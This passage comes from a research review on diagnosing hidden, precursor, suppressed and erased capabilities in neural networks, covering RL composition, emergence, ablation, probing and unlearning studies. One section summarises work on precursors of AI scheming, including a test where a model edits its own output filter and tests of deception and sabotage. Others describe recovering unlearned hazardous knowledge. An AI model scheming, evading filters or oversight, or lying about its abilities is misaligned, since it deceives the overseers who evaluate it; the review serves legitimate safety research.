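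Even if the gain is real, it may not be a new ability. According to the paper's own analysis, training mostly made the model favour strategies it already had, and the main improvement was in how it used the information it found.

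## Precursor capabilities: parts of a skill not yet present

If the half-taught network gets more training and learns long multiplication, it will do so using times tables and column addition that it already had. To call these abilities precursors of long multiplication is to make two claims:

1. The whole skill is absent. No prompt gets the network to multiply long numbers reliably, and neither does any practical number of samples.
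2. The part contributes to acquiring the skill. A network that has it needs less further training than a matched network without it.

The first claim separates a precursor from a dormant capability and, like dormancy, depends on the sampling budget. The second claim is about what further training would do, so a part can be a precursor even if training stops before the skill arrives. For example, Singh and colleagues' frozen second layer helped new networks learn to copy, although the network it came from never learned to.

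### Necessary, earlier and predictive

People who call something a precursor often also mean that the skill can't develop without it, that it always comes first, or that its appearance is a sign that the skill will follow. Research on induction shows that each of these can be true without the others.

Induction is the ability to continue a repeated sequence. If "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier in the text, a model with this ability predicts "Lovelace" the next time "Ada" appears. Transformers usually do this in two steps, much as Singh and colleagues' networks copied labels. A previous-token head records at each position which token came before, and an induction head in a later layer uses this information to find the token to copy.

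*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) examined public checkpoints from three families of language models and found that in each, the previous-token head formed before induction appeared. In OLMo-2, for example, the head had formed by 1 billion tokens of training, when the model showed no sign of induction.

Howe trained 30 small networks that differed only in their random starting points. Networks that formed the previous-token head earlier also learned induction earlier (a rank correlation of 0.977), and the head's formation gave a median warning of 975 training steps. A rule based on the training loss ranked the networks equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning, so it was detecting induction as it emerged.

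A warning sign for a capability should also be absent when the capability is not going to develop. Howe trained ten networks on text without repetition, from which induction cannot be learned, and the previous-token head never formed. Howe then designed an artificial language in which knowing the previous token is useful in itself. In ten runs where induction could not arise, the head formed every time, so the head alone would have given false alarms. Requiring both the head and early signs of copying in the network's behaviour produced no false alarms in either language.

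Showing that the part is necessary for the skill is harder, because it requires preventing the part from forming and seeing whether the skill still develops. Howe's single-layer networks never learned induction, as expected if induction requires two sequential steps. But a single-layer network lacks much more than one head, so this result doesn't isolate the head's contribution.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, did the reverse by supplying the missing part. In language models with 14 to 410 million weights, the ability to continue a repeated pattern appeared abruptly between one checkpoint and the next. The researchers ran the later checkpoint on a prompt, recorded which positions its attention heads attended to, and made up to 16 heads in the earlier checkpoint attend to the same positions. This recovered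 most of the improvement, so the other parts the skill needs were apparently already present in the earlier network. But in a copying task, attending to the right position provides most of the answer. As with the bird features in the image classifier, the intervention may have supplied part of what it was meant to reveal.

Their experiment on an artificial task is better evidence for the second claim. Each output bit depended on three of 16 input bits, and networks normally learned the task in sudden jumps after long plateaus. When the researchers biased the attention heads towards the relevant bits from the start of training, the networks learned smoothly and almost at once.

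Howe and the Baherwani team both chose the skill before looking for its parts. Working backwards from a finished skill is riskier because a network learns many abilities during training, and almost any of them can look like a step towards that skill. The previous-token head in Howe's artificial-language experiment was a complete mechanism with its own use, and nothing about it showed whether induction would follow. So a claim about precursors can be tested only if someone names the skill in advance.

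### Knowing f and g but not f(g(x))

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used a task whose parts are easy to separate from the whole. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first solved problems with the definitions included in the prompts. The researchers then removed the definitions and fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions, so that it had to remember what each name meant.

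A Level 1 problem applies one function, a Level 2 problem applies a second function to the result of the first, and so on. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on problems built from some of the functions and tested it on problems built from the others.

Training on Level 1 alone raised accuracy on single functions to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% at Level 2 and near zero at Level 3 and above. Including Level 2 in the training raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% at Level 3 and from 1% to 15% at Level 4, although the model had not trained on either level. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct Level 2 solutions never raised Level 3 accuracy above 2.6%.

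The kinds of mistake on Level 3 problems changed too. Models without reinforcement learning on Level 2 mostly ignored the composition, for example by analysing only one function, or misread how the functions fitted together. After that training, the model no longer ignored the composition, and its most common mistake was to get a single function wrong.

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the parts mattered, using Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target (for instance, 95 + 18 − 14 = 99). None of the models was trained with reinforcement learning on Countdown. On problems with three numbers, a model that had learned the basics of the game scored about 17%. A model that had also learned to compose string functions scored 35%. A model that could compose string functions but hadn't learned the basics of Countdown failed completely. The researchers don't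 claim that learning the parts beforehand is necessary, since reinforcement learning might in principle teach the parts and their composition together.

The first claim, that the whole skill was absent, is doubtful for Level 2, where the model could already solve many problems given enough attempts. It is more convincing at higher levels. At Level 5, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024, whereas Yue and colleagues' base models caught up as attempts increased.

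Other researchers have found that models can know the parts of a skill and still fail to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills after reinforcement learning but mostly failed problems that required two of them together. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts brought no improvement unless the model had already seen some two-part examples. The paper notes that this finding is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' results. One likely reason is that Yuan and colleagues trained on two-part problems, which their model could already solve occasionally.

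### When there is nothing to reward

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that what reinforcement learning can do depends on the state of the model beforehand, and proposes two measurements of that state. "Full-solution support" is the chance that the model produces a complete correct solution within a practical number of attempts. "Atomic primitive coverage" is how well it performs each step when the tester names the operation and supplies everything that the earlier steps would have produced. If q_j is the model's success rate on step j, coverage is

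c = min q_j, over all steps j,

because one unreliable step is enough to spoil the solution. High and low values of the two measurements give four cases:

- In amplification, both are high. The model can already solve the problem, and reinforcement learning makes it do so more often. Dormant capabilities belong here.
- In the composition-limited case, the model can do every step but almost never produces a whole solution. This is the half-taught network's position.
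- In the acquisition-limited case, both are low. At least one part seems to be missing or unreliable, as it would be for a network that had never learned its times tables.
- In a diagnostic mismatch, the model produces whole solutions but fails the tests of their parts. Qu takes this as a reason to check the tests, or to look for a shortcut or a different method of solution.

Qu tested this on three small language models using two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Each problem required two to four operations, including at least one F and one G.

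Qu first trained some models on F only and others on F and G separately. Qu then trained some models from each group on 100 or 300 examples of mixed sequences. Finally, all the models went through the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded an attempt only if every step was correct. The table gives the average success rate per attempt on 150 new problems, before and after reinforcement learning.

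| Earlier training | Accuracy on G alone | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 sequences | 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 sequences | 0–1% | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G | 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 sequences | 100% | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
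| F and G, then 300 sequences | 100% | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

The fourth row contains the main result. All three models had mastered both operations, but two of them gained nothing from reinforcement learning. If every attempt at a problem fails, there is no success to reinforce, even when the model has mastered every part.

Gemma seems to be an exception, since it also solved none of the test problems beforehand but improved to 47.6%. Qu found in the training logs that Gemma had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once, with 64 attempts at each. That could be as few as six successes in 128,000 attempts. At that rate, the 9,600 attempts on the test problems would include no successes about 64% of the time. A measured success rate of zero therefore doesn't guarantee that reinforcement learning will fail.

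The table also shows that practice with G helped models learn the sequences. After 100 examples, the models that already knew G solved between 4.6% and 54.8% of problems, while the others solved none. But separate mastery of G wasn't necessary, because models that had practised only F could still learn from 300 examples. Mastery of both operations didn't predict success either, since the two models that gained nothing had mastered both. Qu therefore says that the experiments don't establish that testing the parts adds any predictive power beyond measuring how often the model produces whole solutions.

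The models in the third row used G correctly in some complete solutions but almost always failed when asked to perform G by itself. Testing a part in isolation can therefore miss an ability that a model has when it solves the whole problem.

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found a similar pattern with sequences of four string functions. Reinforcement learning alone left accuracy below 3%. Training first on worked compositions raised it to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%.

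The parts of a skill don't always have to be trained before the whole. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, whereas practice on the separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks. How the parts fit together also affects the order in which models learn solutions. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that in Countdown, models mastered solutions that divided the work evenly between two sub-problems before those that required a long, uneven chain.

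### When better parts look like a new skill

A model's score can jump from almost zero to a useful level even if the model learns no new way of combining the parts of a skill. If a task has n steps and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, it completes the task with probability pⁿ. With ten steps, a model that is 80% reliable on each succeeds 11% of the time, and one that is 95% reliable succeeds 60% of the time.

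In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this the "multiplicative barrier". They tested it using four invented systems of calculation, such as adding numbers written in a secret alphabet. They trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families only on single operations, then tested them on problems with two to five operations.

Before training, the models failed some of these problems in all 128 attempts. Training raised the success rate on 22.6% of those failed problems to at least 12.5%, with an average of about 60%. The product of the success rates on the separate steps correlated with success on the whole problem at between 0.69 and 0.96. The correlation was weak for some Llama and Gemma models before training, when their scores were close to zero.

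Wang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning created new capabilities, but their example shows how much this conclusion depends on the number of attempts. If a model gets each of five steps right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem in 0.24% of attempts. It would have a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024. Raising its reliability on each step to 70% would bring its success rate to 17%. In such a case, training may make the model succeed reliably with a method it already had.

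By the same formula, a model that is 90% reliable on single functions should solve 0.9³ = 73% of Level 3 problems if it only has to carry out three functions in turn. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the model that had practiced only single functions solved close to none. So that model could not compose functions, while those in Wang and colleagues' experiment probably knew how to combine the steps and mainly needed to make fewer mistakes.

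Wang and colleagues found that the Llama and Gemma models improved on many of their weaker operations but got noticeably worse at some they had already mastered.

### The dispute over sudden emergence

Researchers had argued about a similar problem when comparing models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion weights scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, but performance rose sharply at 13 billion. If abilities appear this abruptly, testing current models reveals little about what future ones will be able to do.

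Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring might explain some of the jumps. A test that gives no credit for partly correct answers can hide gradual progress. On six tasks, the smaller models assigned more probability to the correct answers while their scores stayed flat. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because jumps also appeared on simple classification tasks.

Schaeffer and colleagues made the stronger argument in 2023 that emergence might be a "mirage" produced by the choice of metric, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises it. A model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time gets the whole answer right only 3% of the time, while one that gets each digit right 90% of the time gets the whole answer right 59% of the time. Steady improvement on individual digits therefore produces a sharp rise in the score on whole answers.

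This explains some of the jumps but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-scored two multiple-choice exams using the probability that each model gave to the correct option. Performance still took off only once a model's pretraining loss fell below a certain level. (Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

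Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found the same on two tests and asked whether weaker models could reveal when the jump would come. They fine-tuned checkpoints of a model with 3 billion weights on increasing amounts of practice material for a task. With more material, weaker checkpoints began to do better than chance. The researchers described performance by

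performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the checkpoint's pretraining loss, E is the loss at which it starts to improve, and A and B set the slope and the starting level. They then fitted a curve to how E changed with the amount of fine-tuning data D,

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C,

and extended it down to the handful of examples that a prompt would contain. The result is a prediction of when models will manage the task without fine-tuning.

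On a broad exam and a set of school mathematics problems, the predictions were accurate for models trained with about four times as much computation as those used to make them. On two other tests, they were accurate only up to about twice as much. Snell and colleagues also predicted that LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve a difficult set of programming problems at around 325 billion weights, but they could not test this because the largest model in the family had only 70 billion.

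They leave open why the method works. Fine-tuning may speed up a change that further pretraining would eventually have brought about, in which case the weaker model has a precursor. Or it may bring out an ability the model already has, in which case the capability is dormant. The forecast could be right either way, so its accuracy doesn't settle which one the model has.

Later work has mostly shifted from debating whether emergence is real to finding measures that predict it. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a comparison of 31 language models on 12 benchmarks, in which lower error at predicting text was closely associated with higher scores (a correlation of about −0.95).

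Baherwani and colleagues add that whether a model acquires an ability depends partly on chance. They compared ten versions of each model size, differing only in their random starting points. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated pattern, but all ten models with 160 million weights did, as did all ten with 410 million. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. Testing only one model at each size can therefore make an ability seem to require a certain size when smaller models sometimes acquire it too.

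### Precursors as early warnings

Testers might be able to spot dangerous abilities in advance if those abilities have precursors. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) proposes a system for doing this. It defines precursory capabilities as "but for" skills, which are simpler skills without which a more advanced one is impossible. In its example, a thief who breaks into a vault needs to know how to pick locks, which requires skill with tools and a knowledge of how locks work. More basically, the thief has to be able to see or feel the vault.

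Pistillo and Stix arrange precursor capabilities in zones leading up to a "red line", a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Each zone depends on the ones before it. One of their examples is scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. The early zones include the system reasoning about itself and recognising that others can affect it. Later zones include reasoning about the need to undermine oversight, and then lying about its abilities or goals. They offer this list only as an illustration.

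They argue that the thresholds in AI companies' safety policies are different, because those thresholds describe levels of capability that don't necessarily cause one another. They want developers to report precursory capabilities to government AI safety institutes as soon as internal tests detect them, before they release the model.

The proposal combines claims about necessity, order and prediction. If a skill is necessary for a dangerous capability, a model that lacks the skill can't have the capability. But a model that has the skill may still be far from having the capability. The skill may also be necessary for only one route to the capability, in which case a model without it could still get there another way.

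Apollo Research, the evaluation organisation where Pistillo and Stix worked, later checked how well its precursor tests had predicted scheming. It had designed those tests in May 2024 and published direct tests of scheming that December. It published the comparison in July 2025 as *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power*.

The precursor tests covered two abilities, self-reasoning and reasoning about what others know. In the first test, a model had to write an email containing a word that a filter was removing from its output, so it had to notice the filter and edit the list of blocked words. In the second, it had to order supplies for a gender-reveal party without letting the parent learn the baby's sex beforehand, which meant deleting two emails. The scheming tests gave models a goal, let them discover that it conflicted with what their developers or users wanted, and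 recorded whether they used deception or sabotage to pursue it. Every test had easy, medium and hard versions, with fewer hints in the harder ones.

Apollo Research ran each test 100 times on each of 22 models. It first compared the results with a published score of general ability. The correlation was 0.816 for the precursor tests and 0.412 for the scheming tests, and only the first was statistically significant. (With 22 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.42 to pass the usual 5% test, so the second only just missed.)

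It then examined how well the precursor tests predicted the scheming tests, in three ways:

- It looked for thresholds that could serve as an alarm. A useful rule might be that no model averaging 0.3 on the precursor tests scores above 0.1 on scheming. Some pairs of thresholds missed few models, but these were often so lenient that the rule was almost trivially true.
- It checked whether models scored higher on the precursor tests than on the scheming tests, as they should if the precursors come first. This was mostly true for the easy and medium versions but not for the hard ones.
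- It tried to predict scheming scores from precursor scores with a straight line. The fit was poor, though better for the easy versions than for the others.

Apollo concludes that this is clearly insufficient for high-stakes decisions. The easy versions were somewhat useful, but the hard ones were uninformative or even misleading. Prediction would be even harder in practice, because evaluators wouldn't know in advance which scheming tests were most predictable.

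The organisation describes the work as a research note, less rigorous than a published paper and based on a small set of tests, and says that other precursor tests may do better. It also found a flaw in its hard precursor tests, which often depended on a single unexpected insight, such as noticing that something is altering one's output. Even very capable models rarely checked for this. A model that scores low on such a test may still be able to reason about itself, just as Qu's models could fail a test of G and still use G in a longer solution. The results are therefore weaker evidence about whether scheming requires self-reasoning than about whether these tests measured it.

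Apollo also acknowledges a different weakness in the scheming tests. They partly measured propensity, since a model capable of scheming might not do it, so even a perfect measure of the component abilities wouldn't fully explain the scores. Apollo recommends that evaluators try to build a direct test of the dangerous capability before settling for tests of its precursors, but accepts that this isn't always possible.

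## Observations that tell the four apart

Networks with the same low score can respond differently to other tests. The table lists six kinds of test and the result expected for each category. "The skill" means the whole capability that the network fails to show, such as long multiplication.

| | Skill at earlier checkpoints | Ablating its components now | Undoing a later change | Many samples or a better prompt | Tests of the parts | Relearning speed |
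|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vestigial | Present | No effect on ordinary inputs | May restore the skill | Succeeds only if the skill is also dormant | Some may pass | Faster, if the leftover is usable |
| Suppressed | Present | Little effect, but ablating the block restores the skill | Restores the skill at once | May get past the block | Pass, unless the block covers them too | Much faster |
| Dormant | No prediction | No effect on ordinary inputs, but a drop when a prompt brings out the skill | Nothing to undo | Succeeds | Pass | Much faster |
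| Precursor | Absent | A drop in whatever the part already does | Nothing to undo | Fails | Some pass, but the combination fails | Faster than a model without the part |
| Erased | Present | No effect | Doesn't restore the skill | Fails | No prediction | No faster |
| Pairs the test can't separate | Suppressed and erased | Vestigial and dormant | Dormant and precursor | Precursor and erased | Suppressed and dormant | Suppressed and dormant |

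### Checkpoints, reversals and prompts

A low score at an earlier checkpoint, like one at the end of training, may mean that the skill was dormant rather than absent. Testers should therefore use the same prompts and the same number of samples on every checkpoint. A high score shows that the network had the skill at that point, but not what happened to it later. Swapping layers between checkpoints, as Singh and colleagues did, can at least show which layers changed.

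If a researcher copies all the old weights back, the skill returns whether later training had suppressed it or erased it. To distinguish the two cases, the reversal has to be too small to contain the skill itself, like the single bias that Samanta and colleagues restored. A change of similar size elsewhere in the network should have no effect.

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous knowledge. Rewording the questions in simple ways, or putting five worked examples in the prompt, could raise accuracy more than tenfold. Recovering knowledge this way shows that it was not erased, but failing to recover it may only mean that nobody has found the right prompt. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) nonetheless counts knowledge as erased if no prompt restores it, while acknowledging that light fine-tuning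 can bring some of it back.

### Probes that learn the task

Researchers train probes on labelled examples, so a probe may learn the task instead of reading the answer from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk using ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations, choosing among 45 tags. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing in ELMo's training would lead it to represent these tags, so a probe had to memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

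| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe predicts the real tags no better than the linear probe, but it can memorise almost any set of tags. Its high accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

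Random labels are an imperfect control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that scored 74% on random tags, even though the paper's other experiments suggested the method was unusually selective. The paper questions the assumption that all success on random labels comes from the probe. Activations usually carry the word's identity, which makes any label attached to that word easier to learn.

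The control also has to match the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all activations at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 of the main probes did better than the control with shuffled labels.

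For the refusal network, the likely shortcut is instead that a flexible probe might learn to multiply the two factors, which any network given "347 × 682" represents. The best control is to train the same probe on a matched network that never learned to multiply. If the probe recovers the product there too, the probe itself is doing the multiplication.

### Ablation when other components compensate

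If disabling a component changes nothing, the component may be vestigial, or other components may have made up for its loss. The best-studied example comes from GPT-2 small, which correctly continues "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads help copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that the model's score for "Mary" is normally 2.57 higher than its score for "John", and that ablating all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the backups together with the three main heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

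McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named this kind of compensation in *The Hydra Effect*. Ablating one attention layer in a model with 7 billion weights made a later attention layer contribute more to the output. This was surprising because the model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favours backups. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation in models of various families and sizes. It was usually incomplete, varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes overshot.

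Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly quiet backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component as long as the rest of the network is intact. Its activations, its gradients and the effect of ablating it can all be the same. They therefore measure the effect of ablating each candidate component u twice, with the main set S in place and with S removed:

score(u) = effect of ablating u without S − effect of ablating u with S.

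In GPT-2 small, this score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that damaged the output about as much, the score did so only 40% of the time. The score therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on the amount of damage.

The same control applies to mechanisms that seem vestigial. A researcher should ablate the old mechanism twice, once with its replacement intact and once with the replacement disabled. If the ablation has an effect only when the replacement is disabled, the old mechanism still works.

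Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensating components are not waiting in reserve. They studied models that judged statements true or false, and adjusted the signal from one or two important neurons by degrees instead of deleting it. They set λ to 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for the opposite signal. Within this range, the contribution of a later component usually followed a straight line:

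contribution = own + γλ.

Suppose that own is 1 and γ is −3. In the normal network the component contributes −2, which works against the correct judgement, and when the signal disappears it contributes +1. A researcher who only deleted the signal would see the component start to support the correct judgement, although it follows the same rule throughout. Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In this formula, a backup is perfectly quiet if own and γ happen to cancel when λ is 1.

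Ahmad and colleagues present this as the single explanation for compensation, which goes further than their evidence. On the task with Mary and John, the formula fitted seven of the ten heads that their method could reach. Gradually adjusting a signal is still a useful control, because it shows whether a component switches on suddenly or responds in proportion to the signal.

Finding different circuits doesn't prove that a network uses different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights. They varied only how common the tokens in the prompts were, and ran each search three times. The circuits differed between common and rare tokens, and even between repeated searches. But connections found only with common tokens also helped with rare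 ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough to recover at least 99% of the performance. The researchers call the apparent differences "phantom specialization".

Someone comparing circuits from two checkpoints could make the same mistake and conclude that training had replaced a mechanism when the search had only selected different connections. To guard against this, researchers can repeat the search on one checkpoint and test every circuit under all the conditions. These tests should keep only the connections that the search selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection from the selected components raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the pattern. Their tests also detected a real difference in six small networks that used separate components for two rules.

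### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Fine-tuning can bring out hidden knowledge, but it can also teach that knowledge again. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) separate the two effects by using facts that reveal little about one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They applied an unlearning method to all the facts, divided them into five sets of 157, retrained the model on four sets and tested it on the fifth. Retraining on the four sets can't teach the model the facts in the fifth, but it can undo a general tendency to withhold such facts.

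They measured

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

Most of the experiments used Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion weights, and three unlearning methods. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was above 88% with every method. For random birthdays taught by fine-tuning, it stayed high with one method but was below 35% with the other two. The rate doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scored 90% on questions with four options, a model that had lost all the facts would score 25% by guessing and have a recovery rate of 28%. So a rate below 35% suggests that very little of the knowledge came back.

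Deeb and Roger ran two checks. They first retrained a model that had never learned any of the birthdays, and it reached at most 31.2% on the fifth set, so the facts were close to independent. They then made a model that was known to still contain the facts by teaching birthdays to the first half of its layers, freezing those layers, and training only the second half to forget. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%. Retraining can therefore detect suppression.

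A low recovery rate is harder to interpret, because retraining on some facts would not recover the rest if the network had hidden each one separately. The method also doesn't suit skills. Training on 412 × 593 helps with 347 × 682, so multiplication problems can't be split into two independent sets, and Deeb and Roger say the same of coding.

Later papers use the same design with different measures. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) retrained models on 10% or 30% of the forgotten items and tested them on the rest, where accuracy had been 0%. Even with 10%, accuracy rose above 60% in the worst case. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) measures recovery as accuracy after retraining minus accuracy after unlearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) points out that this difference is hard to interpret when methods start from different accuracies, so it compares checkpoints with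 nearly the same accuracy before retraining.

Doshi and Stickland recovered almost all of the model's original performance on the forgotten material by training it on unrelated data. Like the random rewards used by Mao and colleagues, this data doesn't give the model the answers.

### Savings

For a skill, researchers can compare how much training the network needs with how much a network that never had the skill would need. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced this idea for human memory in 1885, after finding that people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it. For networks,

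savings = 1 − (examples the model needs) / (examples needed by a matched model that never had the skill).

If a model needs 200 examples and the matched model needs 1,000, savings are 80%. If the capability was erased, savings should be near zero. In Jain and colleagues' counting experiments, which measured training steps instead of examples, the networks that recovered fastest had savings of 78 to 98%, and the slowest had about 33%.

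Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show that savings, or faster relearning, can distinguish networks that behave the same. They trained one small network on English text and all four operations of arithmetic, and a second on the same mix but with more English text in place of multiplication and division. They then trained the first network to imitate the second until their outputs were almost identical. When they taught both to multiply and divide, the first learned much faster. A third network, which started from random weights and went through the same imitation training, learned about as slowly as the second, so imitation had hidden the first network's old skill without erasing it.

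Savings in relearning show that something useful has survived, but it may be much less than the whole skill. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognition networks on one language and then switched them to another in *Lost but not erased*. After a switch from German to French, a network predicted the next piece of a German sentence correctly 25.9% of the time from the audio and the preceding text. It scored 25.4% with shuffled audio, so it was getting almost nothing from the sound of German. Yet it relearned German in 14.3% fewer steps than a network that had learned only French took to learn it.

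Some of that advantage could have come from having learned any earlier language. To control for this, the researchers trained another network on English and then French. The network that had started with German still needed 12.8% fewer steps than this one. They also swapped groups of layers between the German-French and French-only networks, and swapping the earliest layers reduced the advantage most. Training on German had left the network with some useful processing of basic sounds, but not the ability to recognise German speech.

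A matched model is hard to obtain. For a large language model, it would mean removing every text that might teach the skill and then repeating pretraining, which is enormously expensive. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) argues that no true reference model of this kind exists, and instead uses questions about invented people, whom no model could have learned about. That works for facts, but it doesn't provide a model that was trained on the same text as GPT-2 or Llama but never learned to multiply.

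Removing the training data also affects more than the skill. A network that has never practised multiplication has probably seen fewer numbers, and may learn more slowly for that reason alone. Zhou (2026) controlled for this in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* by using invented facts, such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". Some copies of a small language model learned this fact. Control copies saw "Myrorak" and "zoridium" equally often, but in separate statements, and a third group learned a wrong element for Myrorak. Zhou then trained all the copies on other new facts until they had partly forgotten the earlier material, and finally taught them all the correct element.

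Copies that had once known the fact needed about 0.69 fewer updates than the control copies, which is 18% of what a completely new fact required. Copies that had learned the wrong answer had no advantage over the controls, so familiarity with the question doesn't seem to explain the result.

Even this design did not match the copies exactly. Copies that had learned the fact still favoured it slightly before relearning began, and the only training that nearly removed this difference ruined the model. Zhou had also set a limit in advance on how far the copies' answers could differ, but two models with the same history and different random seeds differed by more than that limit. Researchers therefore need several matched models to see how much relearning speed varies by chance.

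The result also depends on how researchers fine-tune. Deeb and Roger note that some training methods deliberately make later fine-tuning slower, which could make a hidden skill look erased. Lee and colleagues tried several learning rates and used whichever recovered the most at each point. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) examined 398 unlearned models and reports that a measurement of their internal activations can predict, before any retraining, how well a model will recover. Zhou notes, however, that it does not reliably predict which individual facts will return.

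For precursors, neither network has ever had the skill, so the matched model must instead lack the supposed precursor.

### Supplying the missing steps

Savings don't show which part of a skill is missing. A researcher can look for the missing part by supplying the answers to earlier steps, as Qu did when testing single operations. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* gives 12 models both correct and wrong answers to earlier steps, on ten image or video tasks divided into 46 smaller ones.

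On reasoning tasks, giving the models correct answers to the earlier steps raised average accuracy from 41% to 72%, so more than half of the errors came from those steps. On spatial tasks, accuracy rose only from 56% to 67%, which suggests that the models were worse at the spatial step itself.

The paper also measures how much each step matters by itself:

S = (accuracy with the step supplied − accuracy without help) / (1 − accuracy without help).

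In one example, supplying a single step raised accuracy from 27% to 65%. Across the tasks, supplying the most useful step gave 84% of the benefit of supplying them all. That step was rarely the one on which models scored lowest when tested separately, so scores on separate steps don't show which step limits the whole skill.

The main difficulty is that supplied answers may do more than supply missing knowledge. On reasoning tasks, 10 of the 12 models also improved when the answers were wrong, probably because even wrong answers showed them how to divide up the problem. Researchers need to test both correct and wrong answers. If only correct answers help, the model was probably failing at an earlier step. If wrong answers help almost as much, the model may have needed only a reminder of the method, in which case the skill is closer to dormant.

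### The multiplication networks, solved

Suppose a researcher drops the easy questions from the multiplication test, so that the calculator, refusal, quick-answer and half-taught networks all score 0%. The researcher also adds two kinds of network for comparison. The erased network could once multiply, but later training overwrote the skill. The untrained networks were trained in the same way as the others, but without any arithmetic. All results below are invented.

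The researcher starts with prompts because they are easy to try. Asking the networks to write out their working raises the quick-answer network's accuracy to 88%, so its skill was dormant. The others stay at 0%. Taking 1,000 samples per question with the original prompt produces only a few lucky guesses.

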